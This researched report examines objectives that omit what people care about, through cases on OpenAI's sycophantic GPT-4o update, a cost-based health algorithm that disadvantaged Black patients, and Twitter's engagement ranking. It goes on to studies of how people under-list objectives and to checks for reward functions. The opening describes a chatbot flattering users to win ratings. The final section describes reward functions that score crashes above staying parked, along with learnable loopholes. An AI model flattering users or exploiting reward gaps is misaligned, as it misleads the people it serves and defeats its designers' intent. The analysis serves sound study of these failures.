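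OpenAI called the restored version more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

Later models did better on tests that OpenAI did not have in April. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the main GPT-5 model performed nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o on an offline sycophancy evaluation. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. In an addendum about an October update, OpenAI announced new evaluation sets and said work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of its standards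 in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. All these figures come from OpenAI itself, and they cover only the faults it had by then learned to look for.

### Health-care cost in place of need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used commercial product. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next, and treated a high predicted cost as a high need for care.

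The objective therefore omitted any illness that did not lead to spending. Sicker people cost more on average, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, and the paper suggests other reasons for the gap, including barriers such as transport, childcare and work, distrust of the health system, and how doctors perceive and treat Black patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls the algorithm a well-known case of *label bias*, where the label is the quantity a model learns to predict.

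The algorithm did well by the usual standard, which was how accurately it predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries had used that standard to evaluate the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one. A check for racial bias in the cost predictions would also have found little. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The developers had also excluded race from the inputs.

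Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health. They linked each score to diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, using records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

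One of the paper's two estimates of how a correction would change who gets help comes from a simulation. It replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which an algorithm has to predict from the year before, so the 46.5% figure measures the disparity rather than forecasting what better software would achieve.

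The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, to see what better software might do. Each row below describes the patients one model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
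| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the model's ability to find expensive patients fell by about a quarter. Someone who compared the two models only by cost would have chosen the one trained to predict total costs.

Doctors could have compensated, because the system also referred patients above the 55th percentile to them for a decision. In practice, 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of risk scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%.

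When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. At publication, they were still working to add such improvements to a future version of the product.

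A more recent method, AEquity, is designed to find this kind of fault with much less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests it on the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and reports that 1,024 patient records were enough to identify the least biased label. But the method can only compare outcomes that somebody has already recorded.

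### Engagement ranking on Twitter

In April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it, watch its video or linger on it for at least two minutes. The ranking did not account for whether users would say they wanted to see the tweets if asked, or how the tweets would make them feel about other people. It had passed the company's own test, because in randomised experiments at Twitter people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a feed in date order.

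In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking from outside the company. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the ranking's short-term effect from the effect of whom people choose to follow. Over longer periods, the ranking also influences whom they follow.

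The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the main differences between the ranked tweets and those in date order. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much ratings vary within the date-order feed.

| What participants rated | Difference with engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
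| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

The last two rows matter most for the objective. People liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, so a general satisfaction survey would have favoured the ranking. The researchers had to look at political tweets separately to find that people preferred the date-order selection for those. A concurrent audit by Bouchaud and colleagues also found that Twitter's ranking selected more emotional tweets than a date-order feed, but it could not rule out that users wanted them.

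Milli and colleagues then simulated a different objective. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, scored each one 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted to see tweets like it, and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this *stated-preference* feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

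If a good feed includes views from the other side, the new objective also omits a factor. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets sharply reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. The simulation could only rearrange about 20 tweets per person, and Twitter had already selected half of them for engagement, so a platform choosing from millions might get different results.

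The audit captures one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. It also does not establish that the ranking changes people's politics. Milli and colleagues cite 2023 experiments on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, who found that ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps after two weeks to three months. Writers may also learn to produce whatever the ranking rewards, an indirect effect that those experiments could not capture.

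### Who noticed, and what they already knew

In all three cases, people found the loss by examining something outside the metric, whether laboratory results, survey answers or the feel of a conversation. This is weaker evidence for a general rule than it appears, because the loss could not have appeared in the metric and undiscovered omissions are never published as cases.

The GPT-4o episode fits the rule least well, because OpenAI knew that sycophancy mattered before the bad outcomes. Its Model Spec already discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that a researcher had identified the risk in 2021 and that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. Testers also sensed a problem before release, but they had no number to set against the A/B results. The pressure on OpenAI came from public complaints rather than from the testers' impressions.

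In the health-care case, researchers had also known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Anyone who connected that finding with an algorithm trained on cost could have predicted the direction of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues showed how large it was and who lost a place because of it. In the Twitter case, theory was right about the general direction but wrong on one point. Milli and colleagues expected the ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring people back, but readers reported more of all four emotions.

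Checking what a metric leaves out also requires access to data about the system. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, as well as data on the patients' later health. They describe this combination as unusual because companies generally keep such systems proprietary. Milli and colleagues could not inspect Twitter's ranking algorithm, so they had to reconstruct its effects from data collected in users' browsers.

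Asking people what they like does not reliably fix an incomplete objective. Survey answers exposed a fault in Twitter's ranking, but OpenAI made its model worse by giving more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, which are also explicit judgements. One difference is that Twitter's users rated content written by other people, whereas ChatGPT's users rated answers that were often about themselves and their own ideas, so flattery could influence their ratings more.

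None of the cases tests the theory that optimising a proxy first helps and then harms, because nobody tracked true utility as optimisation increased.

### Oversight or choice

A critic could object to the word "omission", which suggests that somebody forgot something, and argue that these companies knew what they were leaving out and accepted it for commercial reasons.

The evidence for this is strongest at OpenAI. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure there. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and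 style. Most of the newspaper's sources on this point are anonymous, and OpenAI has an interest in the milder version. But in both accounts, staff raised doubts before the release and the company followed the metrics.

Later events strengthen the critic's case. In August, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for, but that it still tracked whether they returned, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. HH had done well on that measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

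A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already given designers reason to be cautious about making usage a goal. Among 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent use alone is therefore not proof of benefit. The study does not establish that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, since people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more often.

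Still, the release of HH looks more like a misjudgement than a sacrifice of users' welfare for profit. It embarrassed OpenAI, which withdrew it within days. The release criteria were incomplete even for serving OpenAI's commercial interests, because they left out how the public would react to obvious flattery.

The health-care algorithm's designers certainly chose deliberately to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, because the programme existed partly to save money and the whole industry predicted cost too. But the algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and for them the objective omitted a great deal, though it might have omitted very little for an insurer concerned only with spending. The manufacturer's response suggests that it chose the label deliberately but didn't know how that choice affected Black patients. Twitter's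 case is harder to judge, because platforms rarely observe what users say they want, and a company that decides not to ask can remain sincerely unaware of the answer.

The two faults need different repairs. Better tests can reveal a loss that nobody knew about. But if somebody knew and managers went with the numbers anyway, another test may only produce another warning for them to overrule, so the remedy has to change who can stop a release. OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch is a remedy of this kind, though it will help only if the company keeps it when a model that users love makes its testers uneasy in the same way.

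## Why people omit factors they care about

OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its release tests did not measure it. Many omissions happen earlier, when people first try to write down what they want. In several studies by decision analysts, who help people choose by setting out their aims and options, people left out about half of what they wanted at that stage.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney ran three of these studies with business students and reported them in *Generating Objectives* (2008). They use the word "objective" for each thing a person wants from a decision, which corresponds to a factor in this report.

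### How much people leave out

In all three studies, a student tried to list every factor that mattered to her in a particular decision. She then read a master list of about 30 factors, ticked the ones relevant to her, and matched them to the factors on her own list. Bond and colleagues counted a ticked factor without a match as one she had missed.

In the first study, students imagined choosing a business school, a choice they had all recently made. The second repeated this with students on a weekend executive programme. The third involved students who were still looking for a summer internship. They had a week to think about what they wanted, received a reminder after about three days, and were encouraged to consult other people.

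| Average per student | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Factors on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Missed | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The extra week made little difference. In every study, students missed slightly more factors than they produced, though the gap was statistically significant only in the first.

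Bond and colleagues have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. A student who forgets to write down "location" may still notice it when she visits the school. But if an AI assistant ranks schools by her written list, the ranking will leave out location, so the omission can do more harm than it would if she chose for herself.

### Whether the checklist inflates the count

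The students seem to have resisted any temptation to tick everything on the checklist that sounded sensible. They left about half of each master list unticked, and many of the factors they had missed ranked high among their priorities. In the first study, 10% had missed their most important factor and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. In the second study, students ranked the factors a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and the figures were 35% and 79%.

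In the third study, students rated the importance of each factor from 1 to 9. The factors they had missed averaged 6.8, against 7.4 for those they had produced. The researchers also added a made-up factor, "allows me to mentor other employees", which was not on the master list and which no student had mentioned. It averaged 2.9. A second added factor, improving communication skills, was on the master list, but only five students had ticked it. It averaged 4.7, about two points below the missed factors.

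These ratings are good evidence that students did not rate everything as important. The bogus factor is weaker evidence about how students ticked factors, because it appeared only at the rating stage, where nobody could tick it.

The master lists could also inflate the count of missed factors by dividing one concern into several. The internship list included "enhances my resume", "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers" and "could lead to a full-time offer from that firm". A student who had written "good for my career" could match it to all three, but if she matched it to only one, she would appear to have missed the other two.

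Some of the missed items may also be *means objectives*, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. Decision analysts distinguish them from *fundamental objectives*, which people want for their own sake. Bond and colleagues did not separate the two, because the same aim can be a means for one person and an end for another. The difference matters for an AI system's objective because leaving out a means objective may be harmless. For example, leaving out insulated delivery boxes does no harm if the dinner assistant's objective already rewards hot food and the assistant can predict which food will arrive hot.

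Other errors made the students' lists look more complete than they were. One student matched "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" to a factor about meeting senior managers. Bond and colleagues think such generous matching made their results understate how much the students left out. Because there were errors in both directions, "about half" is best read as a rough figure.

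A company's executives did no better. In 1995 Keeney began helping the disk-drive maker Seagate define the aims of a new software business formed from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompting them with topics such as customers and shareholders, then sent each one a written list to correct and extend. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14, or 36%, and individual totals ranged from 8 to 23. Only seven of the 12 mentioned significant profits, and six mentioned shareholder value.

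When Keeney presented the combined list, the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve. Asking for agreement is a looser test than having each manager tick items in private, because a manager can accept a colleague's aim without having held it himself.

### Thinking too narrowly and too shallowly

Bond, Carlson and Keeney looked for the causes in a follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010). They asked 94 students to list what mattered to them in choosing a poster for their room, then showed them 36 possible factors and asked why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% described thinking too narrowly. One explained, "[I] got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". Another 36% described not thinking deeply enough about the question.

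The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A diner who thinks only about convenience may list price, speed and ease of payment, but thinking longer about convenience will not lead her to the temperature of the food. She needs to be prompted to consider another kind of factor. A diner who has thought briefly about the food itself may need only a reason to keep thinking.

People's explanations of their own memory lapses are weak evidence, so the researchers also reanalysed the 2008 data. They sorted each master list into four categories and compared the number of factors each student produced in each category with the number expected if categories made no difference. In the first study, students produced 2.60 factors in their best category, compared with an expected 1.84, and 0.58 in their worst, compared with an expected 1.36. Bond and colleagues take this as strong evidence of narrow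 thinking. But they chose each student's best and worst categories after seeing the results, which would produce some gap by chance even if categories made no difference. The experiments that followed are a better test because they changed the help people received.

### What helped people list more

In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students who were choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.25 factors on their own. After seeing category headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", they added an average of 4.5 more, some of which overlapped with those they had already listed. The first attempt covered 9.6 factors on the master list and the second added 2.9, which left more than nine uncovered. The added factors were nearly as important to the students as the original ones. Every student got both the headings and a second attempt, so the experiment could not show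 which had helped.

The second experiment separated them by changing only the instructions for a single attempt. It used data from 158 people starting an MBA. One group received a blank page, another category headings, and a third four sample factors.

The group with headings wrote 12.7 items on average, compared with 9.2 for the group with a blank page. But when both groups saw the master list, each had missed 7.9 relevant factors. The headings had led people to write more specific items without reducing the number of factors they missed. The group with samples missed 10.8. Bond and colleagues connect this with a finding from memory research that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. A designer who asks users what they want from a dinner assistant, "for example, low prices and fast delivery", may therefore learn less than one who offers no examples.

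The third experiment tested ways of making people think more deeply. In it, 295 MBA students listed what they wanted from an internship. They came up with 6.39 factors on average at the first attempt, and each student then received one of six requests to add more. All but the first request began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their important factors at the first attempt, that the ones they miss matter just as much, and that most people can find more without much extra effort.

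| Request | Factors added, on average | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list, no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, plus four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning made the largest difference. Without it, four out of five students added nothing to an incomplete list. Once students had been warned, the headings brought no statistically reliable further gain, but higher targets did produce longer lists. Across all the requests, students rated the added factors about as highly as the original ones (7.23 and 7.28).

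These figures count items written, and a longer list may not be more complete. In the second experiment, the longer lists left out just as many factors. A student who has to find nine more factors may split one idea into three. Even after the successful requests, the master list contained many factors that students considered relevant but had not listed.

Bond and colleagues recommend that people start by listing every factor they can think of without help, then try to roughly double the number, and only then look at categories, other people's lists or a template. This order keeps other people's ideas from limiting what they think of themselves.

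### Gaps in a finished list

Many reviewers and managers see an objective only after somebody else has written it. An older experiment suggests that they will have trouble noticing what is missing. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, using the example of a car that fails to start.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which college students saw a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. One group's tree had six main causes and a seventh branch for all other problems. Other groups saw trees with three of the six causes removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

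One of the shortened trees omitted the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "other" and 39% to those three causes, so students who saw the shortened tree should have assigned about 46.8% to "other". They assigned only about twice 7.8%, despite instructions that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility, and gave higher estimates for the remaining causes. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a starting failure less likely overall.

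Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they too failed to adjust fully for what was missing.

People may also miss causes left off a fault tree because they reasonably trust that whoever drew it included the main ones, or because they are unsure which branch a problem belongs to. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test these two explanations, credibility and ambiguity, along with how easily causes come to mind. Trust would also be a problem for people reviewing an AI system's objective, since a list of factors looks more complete when an expert wrote it.

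The fault-tree experiments concern causes of failure, so they are only indirect evidence about lists of what people want. Still, they cast doubt on asking a reviewer whether a list looks complete. The internship experiment suggests it is better to tell the reviewer that important factors are missing and ask her to write some down.

### Lists written by language models

A language model could supply a master list of objectives for decisions that have none. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert tested how complete such lists are. They took six organisational or policy decisions for which decision analysts had published carefully developed sets of objectives, and asked GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to write a set for each. They scored the results from 1 to 7 on nine properties, including completeness, and at least one author from each original paper reviewed the scores.

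The median score for completeness was 2.75. For measures to evacuate large buildings, the model produced 20 objectives, but none covered the risk to rescuers or the effect on occupants' friends and relatives. For automated driving, it left out speed and comfort. It did much better on energy decisions for a defence department, scoring 6 with a simple prompt, possibly because the experts had drawn their list from public documents that the model could also have learned from.

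A longer prompt that asked for completeness barely helped. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert also gave the model advice on generating objectives and had it revise its list after expert criticism. Together these steps cut each list to six objectives and improved most of the other scores, but completeness rose only from 3 to 4 for one decision and fell from 5 to 4.5 for the other.

Experts are a high standard for comparison. Keeney, whose work on evacuation was one of the six benchmarks, said both of the model's evacuation lists were "better than most individuals could create". Other models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave broadly similar results, but all are well behind the best models of 2026.

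Simon and Siebert conclude that a model can help people who struggle to identify their objectives. They did not test this by giving people a model and counting the objectives those people added or still missed. A model's list could help people, as the master list did by bringing many forgotten factors to mind, or hinder them, as the four sample factors seem to have done. Simon and Siebert recommend that people write their own list first so that the model's suggestions do not anchor them. Bond and colleagues advise the same order.

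### Causes that better memory would not cure

Someone may remember a factor but leave it out because it is hard to measure. The nine properties that Simon and Siebert used, which come from Keeney's earlier work, conflict in such cases. A good set of objectives should be complete, but each objective should also be measurable, and the information needed to judge the options by it should be obtainable. A diner may care whether a meal will cheer her up after a bad day. If the assistant has no way to predict that, the set of objectives cannot be complete and also rely only on obtainable information.

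Holmström and Milgrom's model of employees who earn bonuses for only some of their tasks applies even when everyone knows what the bonuses leave out. For example, a school that pays teachers according to test scores may leave out curiosity because it can't measure it reliably. If the school cares enough about curiosity, it may do better to pay a fixed salary than to reward test scores.

Analysts also shorten lists deliberately. In an illustration by Bond and colleagues (2010), a decision has 30 objectives, but the formal comparison of options uses only 5. They explain that some objectives are relatively unimportant and that the implications of others may be intuitively clear. The second reason depends on a person making the final choice, because she can apply her intuition. If a system acts on the formal comparison alone, no one considers the omitted objectives.

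Other factors are missing because nobody foresaw the situation in which they would matter. A diner whose food has always arrived hot has no reason to mention temperature. *Facts vs. Fears* cites a 1962 study by Kates, which found that people who managed property on flood plains tended to see no need to worry about losses greater than those from the worst flood they had recently experienced. Asking these people to try harder to remember would not help, and a master list would help only if whoever wrote it had thought of a larger flood.

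Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything, writing down each case is expensive, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies this idea to AI. It points out that human contracts work despite their gaps because law, custom and shared expectations supply the missing terms. A worker hired to carry boxes walks around a vase in his path, even though his contract doesn't mention vases. A robot that optimises a written objective lacks this background unless its designers find a way to provide it.

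On this view, objectives are normally incomplete because people write them for an uncertain world, and more care would reduce the gaps but not eliminate them. The comparison with contracts is limited, though, because parties who disagree about an unforeseen case can renegotiate or go to court, while an AI system may act before anyone knows the case has arisen.

Finally, an objective may have to serve several people who want different things. No objective appeared on more than nine of the twelve Seagate executives' lists. The lists differed partly because executives forgot some objectives, but they may also have differed because the executives wanted different things. The lists alone do not show which differences had which cause.

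For group decisions, Bond and colleagues advise collecting each person's list before any discussion, then merging the lists and removing duplicates. A public agency should also show each group how the merged list accounts for its objectives. Merging separate lists prevents the loudest participant from deciding which objectives are included, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one person's aims against another's. A diner and a courier can agree that cost and safety both matter but disagree about how much extra a safer delivery is worth.

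Merging also cannot recover a factor that matters only to people nobody asked. Keeney interviewed executives at Seagate, so the concerns of customers and the wider public came up only if an executive mentioned them. Half of the twelve executives named an objective for customers and only one named an objective for society, although Keeney's topics included both.

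## Checking a written objective before it is used

A written objective may have gaps however carefully people compile its list of factors. Designers can find some of these gaps by checking the objective on paper, before anyone trains a system on it or lets one act on it. Each of these checks compares the objective with something outside it, such as a pair of real meals or a deliberately wrong answer, so the designer's choice of comparison limits which gaps the check can find.

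### Options that tie on every listed factor

Since Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives, decision analysts have wanted a set of objectives to be complete. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, take this to mean that the set can adequately describe all the important consequences of the options. Roy, in *Coherent Criterion Family and Decision Aiding in the Description Problematic*, has a similar requirement, which he calls exhaustiveness. If a list meets this standard, two options with the same description should be equally good. The *equal-scores test* looks for pairs that break this rule:

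1. Choose two options that have the same value on every listed factor.
2. Show both in full to the people the system serves, including whatever the objective leaves out.
3. Ask whether anyone cares which one they get.
4. If someone does, ask what makes the difference, and write it down as a candidate factor.

Suppose the dinner assistant finds two bowls of noodles that each cost $11 and arrive in 20 minutes, one hot and the other cold. The objective gives both 7 points, but the user wants the hot one. When she explains why, the designer learns that the objective leaves out temperature.

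A single pair like this proves that the list is incomplete. The objective scores meals on price and time alone, so it must give these two the same score whatever weights or formula the designer picks. The proof requires a tie on each factor, not just on the total. A $12 meal that arrives in 10 minutes also scores 7, but a user who prefers it to the hot noodles may value her time more than the designer assumed, in which case the fault is in the weights.

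A user's indifference between two options proves much less than a preference would. If both bowls are hot, the user has no reason to mention temperature. The user may not mention variety either unless the designer compares whole weeks, such as one with seven different dinners and one with the same dinner every night. The answer also depends on who is asked. The diner may not care which of two couriers brings the food, but the couriers care a great deal about which of them has to cross the motorway.

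The available options may also include no ties. The noodle bar, the curry house and the canteen across the city all differ in price and delivery time, so the test has no pair to examine, even though temperature decides which meal the user would choose. The designer can invent a tie, such as the canteen's meal as it is and the same meal delivered hot. But a designer who has never thought of temperature won't invent that pair, and if he writes the descriptions himself, he will describe the hot and cold meals identically.

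Real options have properties that nobody thought to describe, so searching them for ties can reveal more of the factors an objective leaves out. Suppose the delivery app lists 200 meals, with prices in whole dollars from $8 to $20 and delivery times from 10 to 60 minutes in steps of five. That makes 143 combinations. If every combination is equally likely, about 139 of the 19,900 possible pairs will tie on both price and time. The designer can start with the tied pairs whose reviews differ most, and have someone order and eat both meals.

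Ties become rarer as the objective improves. Adding a third factor with five levels cuts the expected number of tied pairs from 139 to 28. A designer can accept near-ties instead, but then a user may prefer one meal because it is four minutes faster. The designer then has to ask again with the times made equal.

Odd trade-offs are another clue that an objective is missing a factor. A user might pay $2 extra to get noodles ten minutes sooner but nothing extra to get a sandwich ten minutes sooner. Price and time can't explain the difference, so an unlisted factor must. In this case, the missing factor is whether the food gets cold.

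These checks cannot show that a list of factors is complete when the system has many options or can find new ones. For a short, fixed menu, the designer can check completeness by asking the user to try every meal and rank them all, then comparing her ranking with the objective's. If the two rankings match, the objective is complete for that user and that menu.

### When to stop adding factors

The equal-scores test could keep producing factors indefinitely, because somebody may care slightly about a detail such as the colour of the lid. Keeney and Raiffa suggested a *test of importance* to decide which factors to include. As Marttunen and colleagues report it, the analyst asks the decision maker whether leaving a factor out could change which option is best. If not, the analyst can leave it out.

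In the dinner scores, the canteen beats the noodle bar by 1.5 points, so a factor that can shift the comparison by at most one point cannot reverse that choice. It could reverse a choice between the noodle bar and the curry house, which are only half a point apart. But if the objective is otherwise correct and adds up its factors, leaving one out can make a single choice worse for the user by at most that factor's range, the difference between its best and worst contributions. A factor with a range of half a point can make each dinner at most half a point worse.

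However, small factors can add up. Five factors with a range of half a point each may look negligible individually, but leaving out all five can lose up to 2.5 points. The designer should therefore also ask whether excluding the whole group could change the choice.

Marttunen and colleagues know of few cases where the test has been used, presumably because answering it in one's head is hard and error-prone. They propose splitting the question in two, so that an expert first rates how important an objective is in general and then how much the available options differ on it. An objective that rates low on either is a candidate for removal.

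The researchers tried this on a completed study of 13 plans for a wastewater system near Zürich, with ten stakeholders and 19 objectives. Clean groundwater matters in general, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the worst plan scored 0.75 for contamination from sewers and the best 0.78, so this objective could hardly affect the choice between these plans. When the researchers removed it and five others, the top-ranked plan changed for only one of the ten stakeholders, whose first and second choices swapped places. One engineer supplied all the importance ratings, so other experts might have removed different objectives.

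The result holds for those 13 plans. Across them, cost and groundwater quality had a correlation of −0.9, so plans that did well on cost tended to do badly on groundwater. If an optimiser could design new plans to save more money, it might push groundwater quality well below 0.75, and an objective without groundwater would not count the loss. The test of importance is safe for choosing from a fixed list, but when a system generates its own options, the designer has to ask how much the factor could change, which is usually more than it has changed so far.

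A designer might want to include everything to be safe. Marttunen and colleagues describe this in public decisions, where lists of objectives tend to grow too long, even though Bond and colleagues found that individuals forget many of their objectives. Some stakeholders add objectives that favour the option they already prefer. Long lists can also distort weights, because people may give an objective more total weight when it is split in two, even though the information is the same.

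### Eight checks on rewards for self-driving cars

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a *reward function* that scores each step a system takes, and the system learns to maximise the total. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 research publications on self-driving cars. They studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for details. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, but failing one of the last four is only a warning.

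| Check | What the designer looks for | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for behaviour that usually helps, in place of the outcome itself | Reward shaping in at least 13 of 19 |
| Preference ordering | Two trips that people and the reward function rank in opposite orders | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving is worth no more than staying parked | All 9 tolerated far too many crashes |
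| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in the trained system that the reward encourages | One car that clung to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that the reward does not measure | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Rewards adjusted until the trained system behaves well | All 8 whose designers described their process |
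| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 |

In the *missing-attribute check*, the designer lists the outcomes that matter to anyone the task affects and marks the ones the reward function measures. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward function that counts progress towards the destination but omits the passenger's experience. A car trained on it may learn to accelerate and brake harshly.

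The check depends on having a good list of factors to compare the objective with. Knox and colleagues list eight: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on the world outside the car. California's transport regulator requires companies to report *miles per disengagement*, the distance a car travels between times when its self-driving mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. This measure covers only two of the eight, distance and a count of one undesirable event. It can also mislead about safety, because safety drivers who take over early prevent collisions but lower the reported figure.

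A designer cannot show that a reward function is complete by checking it against a list of eight entries. The last entry alone covers pedestrians, cyclists, pollution and the climate, and the designer may tick it after measuring only one of them.

The *preference-ordering check* does not require a list of factors. The designer picks two trips that almost everyone would rank the same way and calculates the total reward *G* for each. For every pair of trips *A* and *B*, *G*(*A*) < *G*(*B*) should hold exactly when people prefer *B*. Knox and colleagues compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway through with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten reward functions were described in enough detail to calculate *G*, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher total.

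For example, a reward function might give a car 10 points per kilometre and deduct 20 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip would earn 50 − 20 = 30 points, while a parked car would earn 0. Raising the penalty to 100 would correct the ranking, because the crash would then score −50, below the parked car's 0.

That function would still fail the *risk-tolerance check*. A completed trip earns 100 points, enough to make up for two crashes, and the function gives staying parked the same score as driving with one crash every 10 kilometres. For the two to score the same at one crash every 100,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be a million points. Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine published functions. The most cautious of them would score driving at least as highly as staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as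 their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The functions came from research projects, one of them set in a racing game, so the figures describe how researchers wrote rewards, not the crash rates of cars on the road.

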